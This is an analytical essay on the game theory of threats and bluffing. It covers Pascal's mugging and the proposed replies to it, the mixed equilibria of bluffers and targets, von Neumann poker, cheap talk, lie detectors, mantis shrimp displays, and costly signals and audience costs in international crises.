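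Since the threshold is d/h, a threatener can lower it by threatening something worse. If she demands 10 and threatens a harm of 1,000, the target should yield when p is above 0.01. If she threatens a harm of 1,000,000 instead, the threshold falls to 0.00001. If she can make h as large as she likes, it seems that no amount of doubt would justify refusing.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagines a stranger who threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless given five dollars. In this notation for very large numbers, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

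The target will think the claim absurdly improbable, but a standard way of measuring improbability doesn't justify refusing. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, halves a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra binary digit in the shortest program that describes it. If the mugger writes the number of victims in up-arrow notation, adding an arrow takes only a few digits but increases that number far more than it reduces the probability. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that reasoned this way, since a person would just laugh at the mugger. He would sooner doubt a theory of rationality than pay, but he couldn't satisfactorily explain what was wrong with the calculation.

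Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaces the threat with an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for the 10 livres in his wallet, worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises a magical reward in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days for the one Pascal gives up, so he hands over his wallet. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* treats this version as harder than Yudkowsky's, which a policy of ignoring threats would resolve.

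### Replies to the mugger

One might think Bostrom's Pascal is wrong to assign the same probability to every promise, whatever its size, because bigger claims deserve less belief. This is plainly true of ordinary threats. If a threatener raises the harm she claims from 100 to 1,000, and the target's probability that the threat is genuine drops from 0.15 to 0.005 as a result, the expected harm falls from 15 to 5. That can turn a threat that would have worked into one that won't. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, add that the demand itself is evidence against the claim, since someone with the powers the mugger claims would be unlikely to need Pascal's wallet.

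To justify refusing every possible mugger, though, Pascal must assign probabilities that fall at least as fast as the stakes rise. In Hiller and Hasan's continuation of the dialogue, he says that the chance of receiving x days of bliss is always below one in x million, so the promise is worth less than a millionth of a day. The mugger answers that for every promise of x days, 2^x colleagues are silently promising the same, so the expected reward again grows without limit. Pascal then picks a formula that makes the probability fall faster, but when the mugger asks him to justify it, he has no reason apart from wanting to keep his wallet.

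With a steep enough formula, the target would also have to go on disbelieving the mugger after seeing strong evidence, a problem Yudkowsky later raised in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). Suppose the target gives the mugger's claim a probability below 1 in 10^(10^100), and the mugger then snaps his fingers and conjures up a giant silhouette. Even if that were a trillion times more likely under the mugger's story than under any other, it would multiply the odds by only a trillion, which is far too little to make the claim believable. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* still considers near-certainty that the mugger is lying or mistaken the most promising answer, but concedes that it won't rule out every long-shot gamble.

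One can also accept the tiny probability but deny that it should count for so much. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that this always requires accepting something implausible. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket good for 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one good for 100 years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of working. Anyone who thinks the last ticket is worse than the first must either reject some swap because of a tiny drop in probability, however much larger the prize, or accept that a series of improvements can end in something worse than the starting point. The same choice arises when the outcomes are years of suffering.

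One way to reject a swap is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be. If the target could lose at most a million, his threshold for a demand of 10 would never fall below 0.00001, and he could dismiss Yudkowsky's mugger. But Beckstead and Thomas doubt that suffering has such a limit, since further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. A limit can also make present choices depend on remote events. They argue that improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people couldn't plausibly be trivial just because many great things had happened long ago in distant galaxies. A target with a limit on badness might likewise treat a massacre as trivial because the universe already contained enough suffering.

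He could instead treat very small probabilities as zero, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714, but he would then need to choose a cut-off. One in a million is too high for many purposes, because people routinely guard and insure against risks of that size, as *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out. According to *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* (2025), too few people have discussed where a principled cut-off would lie.

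Whatever cut-off the target uses for ignoring small chances, the result depends on how finely he divides up the possibilities. The chance that a mugger will knock you out in any particular quadrillionth of a second is negligible, but it would be foolish to ignore all of those chances. Beckstead and Thomas revise the rule to ignore only the extreme best and worst ends of the whole range of outcomes, except to break ties, but they think this version is still implausibly timid. Kosonen (2022) considers money pumps a difficult challenge. These are series of trades that a person would accept one by one, although together they are sure to leave him worse off.

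In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek would ignore outlandish possibilities, but not those that are only improbable. Suppose a warlord is withholding medicine from millions of children, and promises to release it in return for your pocket change if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Kaczmarek would pay her, but not a man who promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic, even if the two offers had the same expected value. Snow in Los Angeles is unlikely, but it fits what we know about the world. Kaczmarek first measures outlandishness by how far an event would upset one's picture of the world. But this would let someone torn between two theories of physics ignore an even chance that a home-made device will destroy the planet. In the revised version, an event is outlandish only if it requires models of the world that together get a tiny share of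 one's belief, which brings back a probability cut-off but applies it to models instead of events.

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) avoids a cut-off by requiring a rational agent to choose one option over another only if it stochastically dominates the other, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Tarsney shows that if the agent is uncertain enough about how much value the world contains regardless of what he does, many ordinary gambles with higher expected value become dominant, but those that rest on sufficiently small chances of extreme payoffs do not. The target may therefore refuse the mugger, though paying him needn't be irrational either. The drawback is that the risks the target must take seriously depend on how unsure he is about matters unrelated to the threat.

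Hiller and Hasan's solution keeps ordinary expected-value reasoning. They argue that for every far-fetched way Pascal might gain by handing over his wallet, he has no reason to think he is less likely to gain as much by keeping it. Another visitor from the mugger's dimension might reward him for refusing. The mugger has only drawn his attention to one of these possibilities. Applied to a threat, this would make r, the probability of the harm after yielding, equal to p, so paying would achieve nothing. But the argument works only if the two are exactly equal. In the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*, one reader asks why refusing should make the deaths more likely than paying would. Another replies that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. If that makes p even minutely larger than r, multiplying the difference by 3↑↑↑↑3 makes paying the better choice.

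## Why bluffers adapt to whatever the target looks for

The number of bluffers depends on how often targets pay, so p does too, although a target who compares p with d/h treats it as fixed. If the target in the running example always paid, everyone in a position to threaten him would do so, and most of the threats could be empty. If he hardly ever paid, bluffing would stop being worthwhile.

### The mixed equilibrium

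Suppose 1,000 people could threaten the target. Fifty have c = 1 and would carry out the threat, and the other 950 have c = 20 and would back down. Let π be the share of potential threateners who are genuine, here 0.05. This differs from the target's p, which is the share of genuine threats among those he receives.

There is no equilibrium in which all the bluffers threaten or all of them keep quiet. If all 1,000 threaten, p is 0.05, which is below the yielding threshold of 0.1, so the target refuses everyone. Each bluffer then loses 2 and would have done better to keep quiet. But if all the bluffers keep quiet and only the other 50 threaten, every threat is genuine and the target yields, so any bluffer could gain 10 by threatening too.

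There is a mixed equilibrium, in which bluffers threaten only some of the time and the target refuses only some of the time. He is willing to do either only if p is exactly d/h. If a share b of bluffers threaten, this requires

π / (π + (1 − π)b) = d/h, so b = π/(1 − π) × (h − d)/d.

In the example, b = 0.05/0.95 × 90/10, or about 0.47. So 450 bluffers threaten alongside the 50 genuine threateners, and one threat in ten is genuine.

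Bluffers are willing either to threaten or to stay quiet only if threatening gains them nothing on average. A bluffer gains d = 10 if the target gives in and loses k = 2 if he refuses. If the target refuses with probability x, a bluffer's expected gain is 10(1 − x) − 2x, which is zero when x = d/(d + k) = 10/12, or 5/6. A genuine threatener loses only 1 when the target refuses, so her expected gain at the same refusal rate is 10/6 − 5/6 = 5/6, and all 50 genuine threateners make the threat.

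The bluffers may differ slightly in how much they would lose by backing down. The 450 with the least to lose would then threaten and the rest wouldn't, so no one has to choose at random.

If the target refuses all 500 threats, he suffers 50 harms of 100 each, a total loss of 5,000. He loses the same amount if he pays all 500, or if he pays some and refuses the rest, so a target who knows p exactly does no better than one who decides at random. He still has to avoid a reputation for paying more than one time in six, because all 950 bluffers would then threaten him.

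The threateners gain hardly any of what he loses. He loses 833 by paying about 83 times and 4,167 by refusing about 42 genuine threats. The bluffers collect 750 in payments and lose 750 when he refuses them. Without bluffers, he would lose only 500, and each genuine threatener would gain 10 instead of less than 1. Genuine threateners therefore have a strong reason to distinguish themselves from bluffers, even at some loss to themselves.

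If π is above d/h, the target can't deter bluffers. Even if every bluffer threatens, p stays above the threshold, so the target always yields and the bluffers always gain.

| Genuine share π | Bluffers who threaten | p after a threat | Target refuses | Average loss per potential threatener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9% | 0.1 | 5/6 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 47% | 0.1 | 5/6 | 5 |
| 0.09 | 89% | 0.1 | 5/6 | 9 |
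| 0.2 | 100% | 0.2 | never | 10 |

In the mixed equilibrium, each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs, so increasing a bluffer's loss from backing down does not reduce bluffing. If that loss were 5 instead of 2, 47 percent of bluffers would still threaten, but the target would refuse two times in three instead of five in six. If the harm rose from 100 to 150, the target would refuse as often as before, but 74 percent of bluffers would threaten.

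There is also an equilibrium in which nobody makes threats because the target would refuse. It requires the target to believe that an unexpected threat is probably a bluff. That belief is strange because a genuine threatener loses less than a bluffer if the target refuses, so she is more likely to try. The target wouldn't need this belief if he could commit to refusing, but being able to commit would change the game.

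### Bluffing in poker

The mathematician John von Neumann found the same kind of balance in a simplified version of poker. Ferguson and Ferguson solve the game step by step in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*. Two players each put 1 into the pot and receive a random number between 0 and 1 as a hand. The first player can check, in which case the higher hand takes the pot, or bet 2. If he bets, the second player can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding 2, in which case the higher hand takes everything.

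In equilibrium, the first player bets with hands above 7/9 and also with hands below 1/9, so one bet in three is a bluff. With a middling hand, the second player beats only the bluffs. If she calls, she has one chance in three of winning 4 and two chances in three of losing 2, which averages zero, the same as folding. She calls with hands above 5/9. The first player gains 1/9 per deal on average, and would gain less if he bet only with good hands.

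A poker player bluffs with his worst hands rather than his middling ones. He expects to lose if the other player calls a bluff, so the strength of his hand hardly matters to the bluff. But a middling hand may win if he checks, so bluffing with it would be a waste. Ferguson and Ferguson note that professional gamblers know this.

*Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives formulas that match those of the threat game. If the pot holds K and the bet is 1, a player should call a possible bluff with probability K/(1 + K). In the threat game, the bluffer can win 10 and risks 2, so K is 5 and the formula gives 5/6. If the bettor appears to have the better hand with probability P, he should bluff with probability P/(1 − P) × 1/(1 + K) when he doesn't have it. The last fraction is what the other player loses by calling a good hand divided by what she gains by calling a bluff. For the target of a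 threat, this fraction is 90/10, because refusing leaves him 90 worse off than paying if the threat is genuine and 10 better off if it is a bluff. Good hands therefore outnumber bluffs in poker, while the threat game can have nine bluffs for every genuine threat.

Bluffing in these games doesn't always require a random choice. In *von Neumann and Newman Pokers with Finite Decks*, Krityakierne, Thanatipanonda and Zeilberger (2024) found that with three cards and a bet of 1, a player holding the lowest card should bluff one time in three. With seven cards and a bet of 2, he can follow a fixed rule of betting on the 1, the 6 and the 7, because the deal is random enough. But Norman shows in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* that the fixed rule in von Neumann's game is no longer an equilibrium if the bettor can choose among many bet sizes. In his solution for that case, players with low hands bluff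 at random. A threatener who can choose how much to demand is in a similar position.

### When words that cost nothing can inform

A target might hope to learn something from what the threatener says. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and can't be checked. Farrell and Rabin argue in *Cheap Talk* (1996) that such messages can be informative when the speaker would suffer from misleading the listener. In their example, a firm wants to give Sally a demanding job if she is able and an easier one if she isn't. If an able Sally would be bored in the easy job and a less able Sally overwhelmed in the demanding one, the firm can ask her which she is. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will say she is able, and the firm learns nothing by asking.

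When a speaker's interests differ somewhat from the listener's, vague statements can be believable where precise ones are not. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that, in equilibrium, such a speaker reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The closer her interests are to the listener's, the more she can convey.

Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and she would like the firm to think it is 0.05 higher than it is. The firm couldn't trust an exact figure from her, because she would inflate it. But it could trust her to say "low" below 0.13, "middling" from there to 0.47 and "high" above that, and take the middle of the range she names as its estimate. If her ability is 0.4, she would like the firm to believe 0.45. She truthfully says "middling", because the resulting estimate of 0.3 is closer to 0.45 than the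 estimate of about 0.73 she would get by saying "high".

A bare threat is like the case where Sally always wants the better job. A genuine threatener and a bluffer both gain 10 if the target yields, so both want to frighten him as much as possible. Neither would exaggerate less out of fear that he might take the threat too seriously.

In the running example, a bluffer loses 2 if the target refuses, so some bluffers keep quiet and a threat raises the target's estimate from 0.05 to 0.1. But anything she adds to the threat, such as "I really mean it", is cheap talk. In an earlier illustration, genuine threateners named an exact date more often than bluffers did, so a date was useful evidence. Once the target started paying only people who named a date, every bluffer who threatened him would name one, as would the genuine threateners who hadn't before, and he would learn nothing from a date.

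The target can still learn from the threatener's words what she wants and where to leave the money, since both bluffers and genuine threateners want him to know that.

Farrell and Rabin suggest two tests for statements about what the speaker will do. A statement is "self-signaling" if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and "self-committing" if being believed would give her a reason to do what she said. "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner", said to a friend who wants to eat with you, passes both. A bluffer's threat fails both, because she wants the target to believe it although it is false, and his belief gives her no reason to carry it out if he refuses anyway.

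Some statements are self-committing without being self-signaling. Suppose two hunters can each go after a stag, which takes both of them, or after rabbits. If one convinces the other that she will hunt the stag, then hunting it becomes her best choice. But she would want the other to believe her even if she were going after rabbits, because she would then have less competition for them. Robert Aumann concluded that her statement isn't credible. Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talking would still help the hunters a good deal.

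In Dufwenberg and colleagues' model, being believed can make a player angry enough to carry out his threat, but he would want to be believed even if he weren't prone to anger. In the laboratory, threats gave some information about who would punish. Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. Neither observation helps much against a professional extortionist, who has had practice and may have chosen the work because lying comes easily.

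### Adding a lie detector

Perhaps the target can look for something the threatener doesn't control. In *Deception by Design*, Pawlick and Zhu (2015) study a signalling game in which lying sometimes leaves detectable signs. A company's network contains normal computers and "honeypots", decoys set up to trap intruders. The company describes each machine as one or the other, truthfully or not, and an attacker decides whether to attack it. He gains 15 from attacking a normal machine and loses 22 from attacking a honeypot. The company loses 10 if he attacks a normal machine, gains 1 if he leaves it alone, and gains 5 if he attacks a honeypot.

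Without a detector, the attacker ignores the descriptions. He attacks every machine if more than about 60 percent of them are normal, and none otherwise. Pawlick and Zhu then give him a detector that raises an alarm for 80 percent of false descriptions and 50 percent of true ones.

| Normal machines | Attacker, no detector | Attacker, detector | Company, no detector | Company, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
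| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −1.9 |
| 65% | 2.1 | 3.0 | −4.8 | −3.1 |
| 90% | 11.3 | 11.3 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

When nearly all the machines are of one kind, the detector is too weak to change the attacker's decision. In the middle range it always helps him, but its effect on the company depends on what he would have done without it. When 50 percent of the machines are normal, he would have attacked none of them, but with the detector he attacks some. When 65 percent are normal, he would have attacked every machine, but with the detector he leaves 38 percent of the normal ones alone, so the company also benefits, even though the detector is meant to expose its deception.

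The same thing happens with threats. The test used earlier flags 80 percent of genuine threats and 20 percent of bluffs. If the target yields only to flagged threats, a bluffer has a 0.2 chance of success, which is more than the 1/6 she needs, so all 950 bluffers threaten instead of 450. The target is still better off, because he now pays most of the genuine threateners instead of refusing them.

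| Test, with π = 0.05 | Bluffers who threaten | Target's loss per potential threatener | Genuine threatener's gain | Bluffer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Flags 80% of genuine threats, 20% of bluffs | 100% | 3.3 | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Flags 95% of genuine threats, 5% of bluffs | 2.5% | 0.7 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Perfect | 0% | 0.5 | 10 | 0 |

The weaker test makes everyone better off, including bluffers, and doubles the amount of bluffing. To discourage bluffers, a test must let through fewer than k/(d + k) of them, which is one in six here. With the 95 percent test, so few bluffers make threats that even unflagged threats are often genuine, and the target has to pay about one in eight of those too.

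If π were 0.2, a target without a test would pay every threatener. The 80 percent test would reduce his loss, but it would also cut a genuine threatener's gain from 10 to 7.8 and a bluffer's from 10 to 0.4. Threateners, like the company, benefit from the other side's detector only when the other side would otherwise have treated them badly.

A detector's balance between false alarms and missed lies also affects how often people lie. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) finds that "aggressive" detectors, which catch most lies but raise many false alarms, induce more truthful messages than "conservative" ones, which raise few false alarms but miss more lies.

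All these results depend on the liar being unable to change the detector's error rates. That assumption may be reasonable for some honeypots. Pawlick and Zhu describe a way to spot them by timing certain instructions, which run more slowly on the virtual machines that can serve as decoys. The assumption is much less reasonable for a detector that relies on wording or tone, because a bluffer who knows which cues it uses can practise. People are already poor detectors, and in a study of fake product reviews that Pawlick and Zhu cite, two out of three human judges did not do significantly better than chance.

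### Mantis shrimps that bluff

Bluffing can also persist among animals, though they presumably don't calculate equilibria. *When Less is More* (2025) notes that a variant of a simple lying game can represent mimicry, in which one species copies the appearance of a poisonous one. Bluffing within a species is more surprising, since its members meet each other's threats all the time. *When honesty and cheating pay off* lists fiddler crabs, American goldfinches and mantis shrimps among the animals that bluff their own kind in disputes.

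Mantis shrimps of the genus *Gonodactylus* live in cavities and fight over them with club-like limbs. For four to ten days after moulting, they are too soft to hurt a hard-shelled rival. In a 1983 experiment summarized by Mykietiak (2010) in *Best Annotated Bibliography 2009*, Rick Steger and Roy Caldwell let an animal settle in a cavity and then introduced a hard-shelled intruder. Newly moulted residents made the threat display, leaning out with their limbs spread, in 15 of 17 trials. Hard-shelled residents made it in 4 of 19 and tended to attack instead. When an intruder called the bluff, the newly moulted resident always fled.

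An intruder that sees the display should therefore think the resident is more likely to be soft than before, but retreating may well still be the better choice. If one resident in ten has just moulted and residents behave as they did in the experiment, about 32 percent of displays come from soft animals and 68 percent from hard ones. An intruder that pressed on would then face a dangerous opponent about two times in three.

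The biologist Eldridge Adams watched hundreds of confrontations between mantis shrimps. According to the University of Rochester, where Adams worked, newly moulted animals often drove off their opponents although they "would be readily killed in a fight". Adams and the mathematician Michael Mesterton-Gibbons built a game-theoretic model in which such bluffing is stable, whereas biologists had thought it would become so common that animals would stop responding to threats. In the model, both the strongest and the weakest animals threaten, just as von Neumann's first player bets with his best and worst hands. A newly moulted resident has little to lose by bluffing, since it couldn't have defended its cavity anyway. Bluffing also stays limited because each animal is soft for only a few days after a moult.

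The 1983 experiment involved only 36 trials, and displays don't always settle a dispute. *Communication and Combat The Function of Ultrafast, Ritualized Striking in Mantis Shrimp* later reported that 33 of 34 contests between mantis shrimps of equal size involved striking, and that displays did not indicate how hard an animal could hit. The rivals instead judged which of them was stronger by taking turns striking each other's armoured tailplates.

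## Costly signals that a bluffer would not copy

Bluffers can copy anything a genuine threatener says, so she should be willing to accept a loss to send a signal that sets her apart, provided that bluffers wouldn't find the signal worth sending too.

Suppose the target yields to anyone who sends the signal and refuses everyone else. The signal then separates genuine threateners from bluffers if genuine threateners do better by sending it than by staying silent, and bluffers do not. Requiring a large sacrifice does not guarantee this separation. If both types would sacrifice up to the same amount to make the target yield, increasing the required sacrifice deters both at the same point.

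Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways a state's leaders can signal that they mean what they say. They can "sink costs" by paying up front for something like a troop mobilization, whatever happens later. Or they can "tie hands" by arranging to suffer if they back down, for example by making a threat in public so that voters will punish them for dropping it. Political scientists call that punishment an audience cost.

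### Costs paid at once

Suppose every target would yield to a threat he believed. A successful threat is worth 10 to a bluffer and to a genuine threatener, so a bluffer would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to be believed. The sunk cost must therefore be at least 10 to deter her, which leaves the genuine threatener with no gain either. The genuine threatener's willingness to carry out the threat gives her no advantage, because no target refuses.

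Sunk costs work better as signals if genuine threateners want the prize more than bluffers do. If the prize were worth 30 to a genuine threatener and 10 to a bluffer, the genuine threatener could burn 10 and still come out 20 ahead, while a bluffer who did the same would gain nothing. Models of international crises often assume something like this by defining a resolved state as one that values the disputed territory enough to fight for it. Genuine and bluffing extortionists are less likely to differ in this way when they demand money, because a bluffer can spend it just as well.

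A sunk cost can also separate genuine threats from bluffs, though barely, if some targets refuse whatever signal they see, perhaps because they can't pay or never give in on principle. Suppose half of all targets always refuse. Before paying for any signal, a genuine threatener gains 10 half the time and loses 1 the other half, for an average of 4.5. A bluffer loses 2 when refused, so she averages 4. A sunk cost of 4 therefore deters the bluffer and leaves the genuine threatener 0.5.

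Altman and Quek (2024), in *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, reviewed the examples in the mainstream international relations literature and found almost no clear-cut cases of states doing so. They argue that states would usually rather spend the money on improving their chances in a war or on paying some of its costs in advance. Even mobilization, the standard example, is not a pure case, because it makes victory more likely as well as costing money.

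### Costs paid only on backing down

A threatener who ties her hands adds to her losses only if the target refuses and she backs down. Suppose again that half of all targets refuse regardless, and that anyone who wants to be believed must raise k, her loss from backing down, from 2 to 10. A bluffer would then gain 10 from the half who yield and lose 10 to the half who refuse, so she has no reason to threaten. A genuine threatener still averages 4.5, because when a target refuses she would rather carry out the threat and lose 1 than back down and lose 10.

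Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, notes that Fearon's two kinds differ in when the signaller pays and in whether the cost depends on her later actions, which leaves room for two more kinds. "Installment costs" are paid over time whatever happens, like the cost of maintaining American nuclear weapons at bases in allied countries. They resemble sunk costs, except that the target may doubt whether the payments will continue. A state pays "reducible costs" at once but can offset them by carrying out its threat. For example, a state that buys weapons in advance has less to spend if it fights. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States evacuated the families of its personnel at Guantanamo Bay, which would have reduced its losses in a war.

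In the running example, a reducible cost could be a deposit that the threatener gets back only by carrying out the threat. A bluffer would lose the deposit every time, but a genuine threatener would lose it only when the target yields.

| Signal, if half of all targets refuse regardless | Least amount that deters bluffers | Genuine threatener's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Paid at once, never returned | 4 | 0.5 |
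| Paid at once, returned if she carries out the threat | 4 | 2.5 |
| Lost only if she backs down | 10 | 4.5 |

### When the bluffer binds herself too

Tying hands has a different effect if only a tenth of targets refuse regardless. With k at 10, a bluffer would average 8 if all the other targets yielded. Bluffing would stay worthwhile unless she lost at least 90 by backing down. But once k is above 20, she would rather carry out the threat and lose 20 than back down. If she binds herself this way, she averages 7, so she does it, and her threat becomes genuine.

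A bluffer gains by binding herself to carry out her threat whenever fewer than a third of targets refuse. Once bluffers do this, targets can believe every threat, but those who refuse are in much more danger. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 potential threateners are genuine, each of the 1,000 has one target, and 100 of the targets refuse regardless. If only the genuine threateners make threats, about 5 of those 100 targets suffer the harm. If the other 950 also make threats and bind themselves to carry them out, all 100 do.

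Fearon found a similar trade-off in a model of signaling between states. In the model's equilibria, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but tying their hands creates a greater risk of war.

That advantage depends on how large an audience cost a leader can create. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender who threatens to fight if a challenger attacks, so the challenger is the target of the threat. Some challengers want the prize enough to attack even a defender who is sure to fight. To prevent bluffing, the audience cost must be large enough either to make bluffing unprofitable or to make backing down worse than fighting, whichever takes less. In the running example, making bluffing unprofitable takes an audience cost of 10 if half of the targets refuse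 regardless and 90 if a tenth do, while making backing down worse than fighting takes 20 in both cases.

If the defender can't create an audience cost that large, unresolved defenders start to bluff. Challengers who would have left a resolved defender alone now attack because they suspect a bluff, and some of them end up at war, so war is more common than with sunk costs. If every defender sends the strongest signal available, the signal carries no information. A larger available audience cost then only makes unresolved defenders lose more when a challenger calls their bluff.

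### Fixing the signal in advance

Sawada and colleagues propose another way to signal, in which the defender commits to a rule before it knows how much it will value the prize. The rule specifies which costly act the defender will perform if it turns out to be resolved and which it will perform if it does not. The defender remains free to decide whether to fight.

A signal usually has to be costly to keep unresolved defenders from imitating it. If the rule is binding, they can't imitate it, so a resolved defender can use the least costly act that the challenger can see and distinguish from an unresolved defender's act.

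In one of the paper's numerical examples, a resolved defender values the prize at 3 and an unresolved one values it at 0.8, and 40 percent of challengers would stay away from a defender they knew to be resolved. An unresolved defender could therefore gain 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 by passing for a resolved one. Without the rule, a resolved defender would have to burn at least 0.32 to stand out. With the rule, it needs to burn only 0.1, the smallest amount available.

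The defender can save still more by having whichever type is less likely burn the money. Suppose the defender has a 90 percent chance of being resolved. It would burn about 0.29 on average without the rule and 0.09 with the rule as just described. If the rule instead tells an unresolved defender to burn the 0.1 and a resolved one to do nothing, the average falls to 0.01. Doing nothing now reveals resolve, while burning money reveals weakness. This reversal saves money whenever the chance of being resolved is above one half.

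Compared with audience costs too small to prevent bluffing, the rule gives the defender a higher average payoff and leads to less war. Audience costs large enough to prevent bluffing do better than the rule, because nobody incurs them.

The signal works only if the challenger believes that the defender will follow the rule. Under the reversed rule, an unresolved defender must send a costly signal that it won't fight, and the challenger then attacks. The defender would much rather do nothing and be taken for resolved.

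Sawada and colleagues suggest using laws or automated systems to make the rule binding, and mention the American DEFCON system of military alert levels as a partial precedent. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara advised against lowering the alert that day because the Russians would notice at once, although the alert was using up many spare parts. But this example also shows officials considering how the other side would interpret the alert level when they chose it, and a binding rule would remove that discretion. It may also be hard to write a law that detects a government's willingness to fight. Sawada and colleagues leave rules that a defender can sometimes override to future research. A lone extortionist has even less use for the idea, since she probably knows her own costs from the start and has no legislature to bind her.

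Doing nothing can sometimes show strength without any such rule. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To consider cases where the audience also has other, less reliable information about the sender. Middling types send a costly signal so that nobody mistakes them for the weakest. The strongest can rely on the other information to prevent that mistake, so they set themselves apart from the middling types by not signalling.

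### Evidence on audience costs

In a 2007 survey experiment, the political scientist Michael Tomz tested whether the public punishes empty threats. Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened to intervene in a crisis and then backed down than of one who stayed out from the start. Their disapproval was stronger the further the president had escalated before backing down. Davies and Johns (2013), in *Audience Costs Among the British Public*, found that a British prime minister who backed down would also face disapproval, but that escalating further would not increase it. A limited use of force tended to reduce disapproval, because people thought it more consistent. Disapproval was stronger among people who were more engaged in politics, which makes it more likely to affect elections.

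Researchers who study real crises have been less convinced by the theory. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), a study of crises since 1945, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argue that it ignores strong incentives that shape how prudent leaders and publics act, and that authoritarian leaders who are threatened may not understand their opponent's domestic politics. John F. Kennedy's televised speech about the blockade of Cuba is a standard example of a leader tying his hands, but in their account Khrushchev acted as though he didn't understand how backing down would hurt Kennedy politically. Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them.

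Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs* (2012), share these authors' ambivalence about the theory but are not convinced by their evidence. Selection may be part of the problem, as it was in the dispute over how often deterrence works. A target who sees that the threatener would lose too much by backing down may give way before a crisis begins, so the crises that historians study may be the ones in which audience costs were low. Sawada and colleagues consider the evidence that audience costs exist stronger than the evidence that they are usually large enough to keep a leader from backing down. They also refer readers to Shiping Tang's 2026 meta-analysis of the case studies.

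Audience costs can persuade a target only if he knows about them. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) tested this on 1,404 Americans in October 2025. In the scenario, a foreign country objected to an American military base in a neighbouring state. Its leader either threatened to remove the base by force or made no threat, and then did nothing. Participants said whether they thought the leader's own people approved of how he had handled the situation.

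The share who thought so was 28.6 percentage points lower after an empty threat than after no threat. The gap was 27.1 points when the country was a democracy and 30.0 when it was a dictatorship, a difference small enough to be chance. Before learning the outcome, participants who read about a threat were more likely to expect an attack, by 21.8 points for the democracy and 23.7 for the dictatorship.

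Takei and colleagues conclude that democratic and autocratic leaders can both tie their hands effectively. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this than for the claim that people notice audience costs. A dictator may be able to ignore public disapproval more easily than an elected leader. Participants may also have expected an attack simply because the leader had said he would attack. In the running example, they recognized that the threat had raised k, but the experiment doesn't show whether k rose from 2 to 3 or from 2 to 10.

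### How people read costly signals

Targets may also fail to draw the right conclusion from a cost they can see. In three experiments in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016), signallers who were randomly given high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts. But receivers were about as likely to give in without the sunk cost as with it, even though the game had only one separating equilibrium, in which receivers could tell from the cost who was resolved. When the threat cost nothing to send, 51 percent of receivers gave in online and 56 percent in the laboratory.

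The cost in those experiments was low, so Quek later varied it. In a December 2017 experiment, 1,707 American adults read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a piece of territory. Each read about one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ended at "extremely costly". They rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

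| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For the first three kinds, a low-cost signal was no more convincing than a free one. Its ratings were slightly lower, but the difference could be due to chance. One explanation, which Quek credits to Fearon, is that a low-cost signal suggests the sender isn't resolved enough to send a stronger one. Only reducible costs made the threat more convincing at both levels.

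The first column is a reason for caution because its average ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45, even though a cost of 0 should mean much the same thing in all four versions. Differences in wording probably explain much of that gap, which is nearly three times the effect of raising the tied-hands cost from 0 to 10. Reducible costs look especially powerful partly because their rating at a cost of 0 was so low. At a cost of 10, their rating is almost the same as the one for tied hands.

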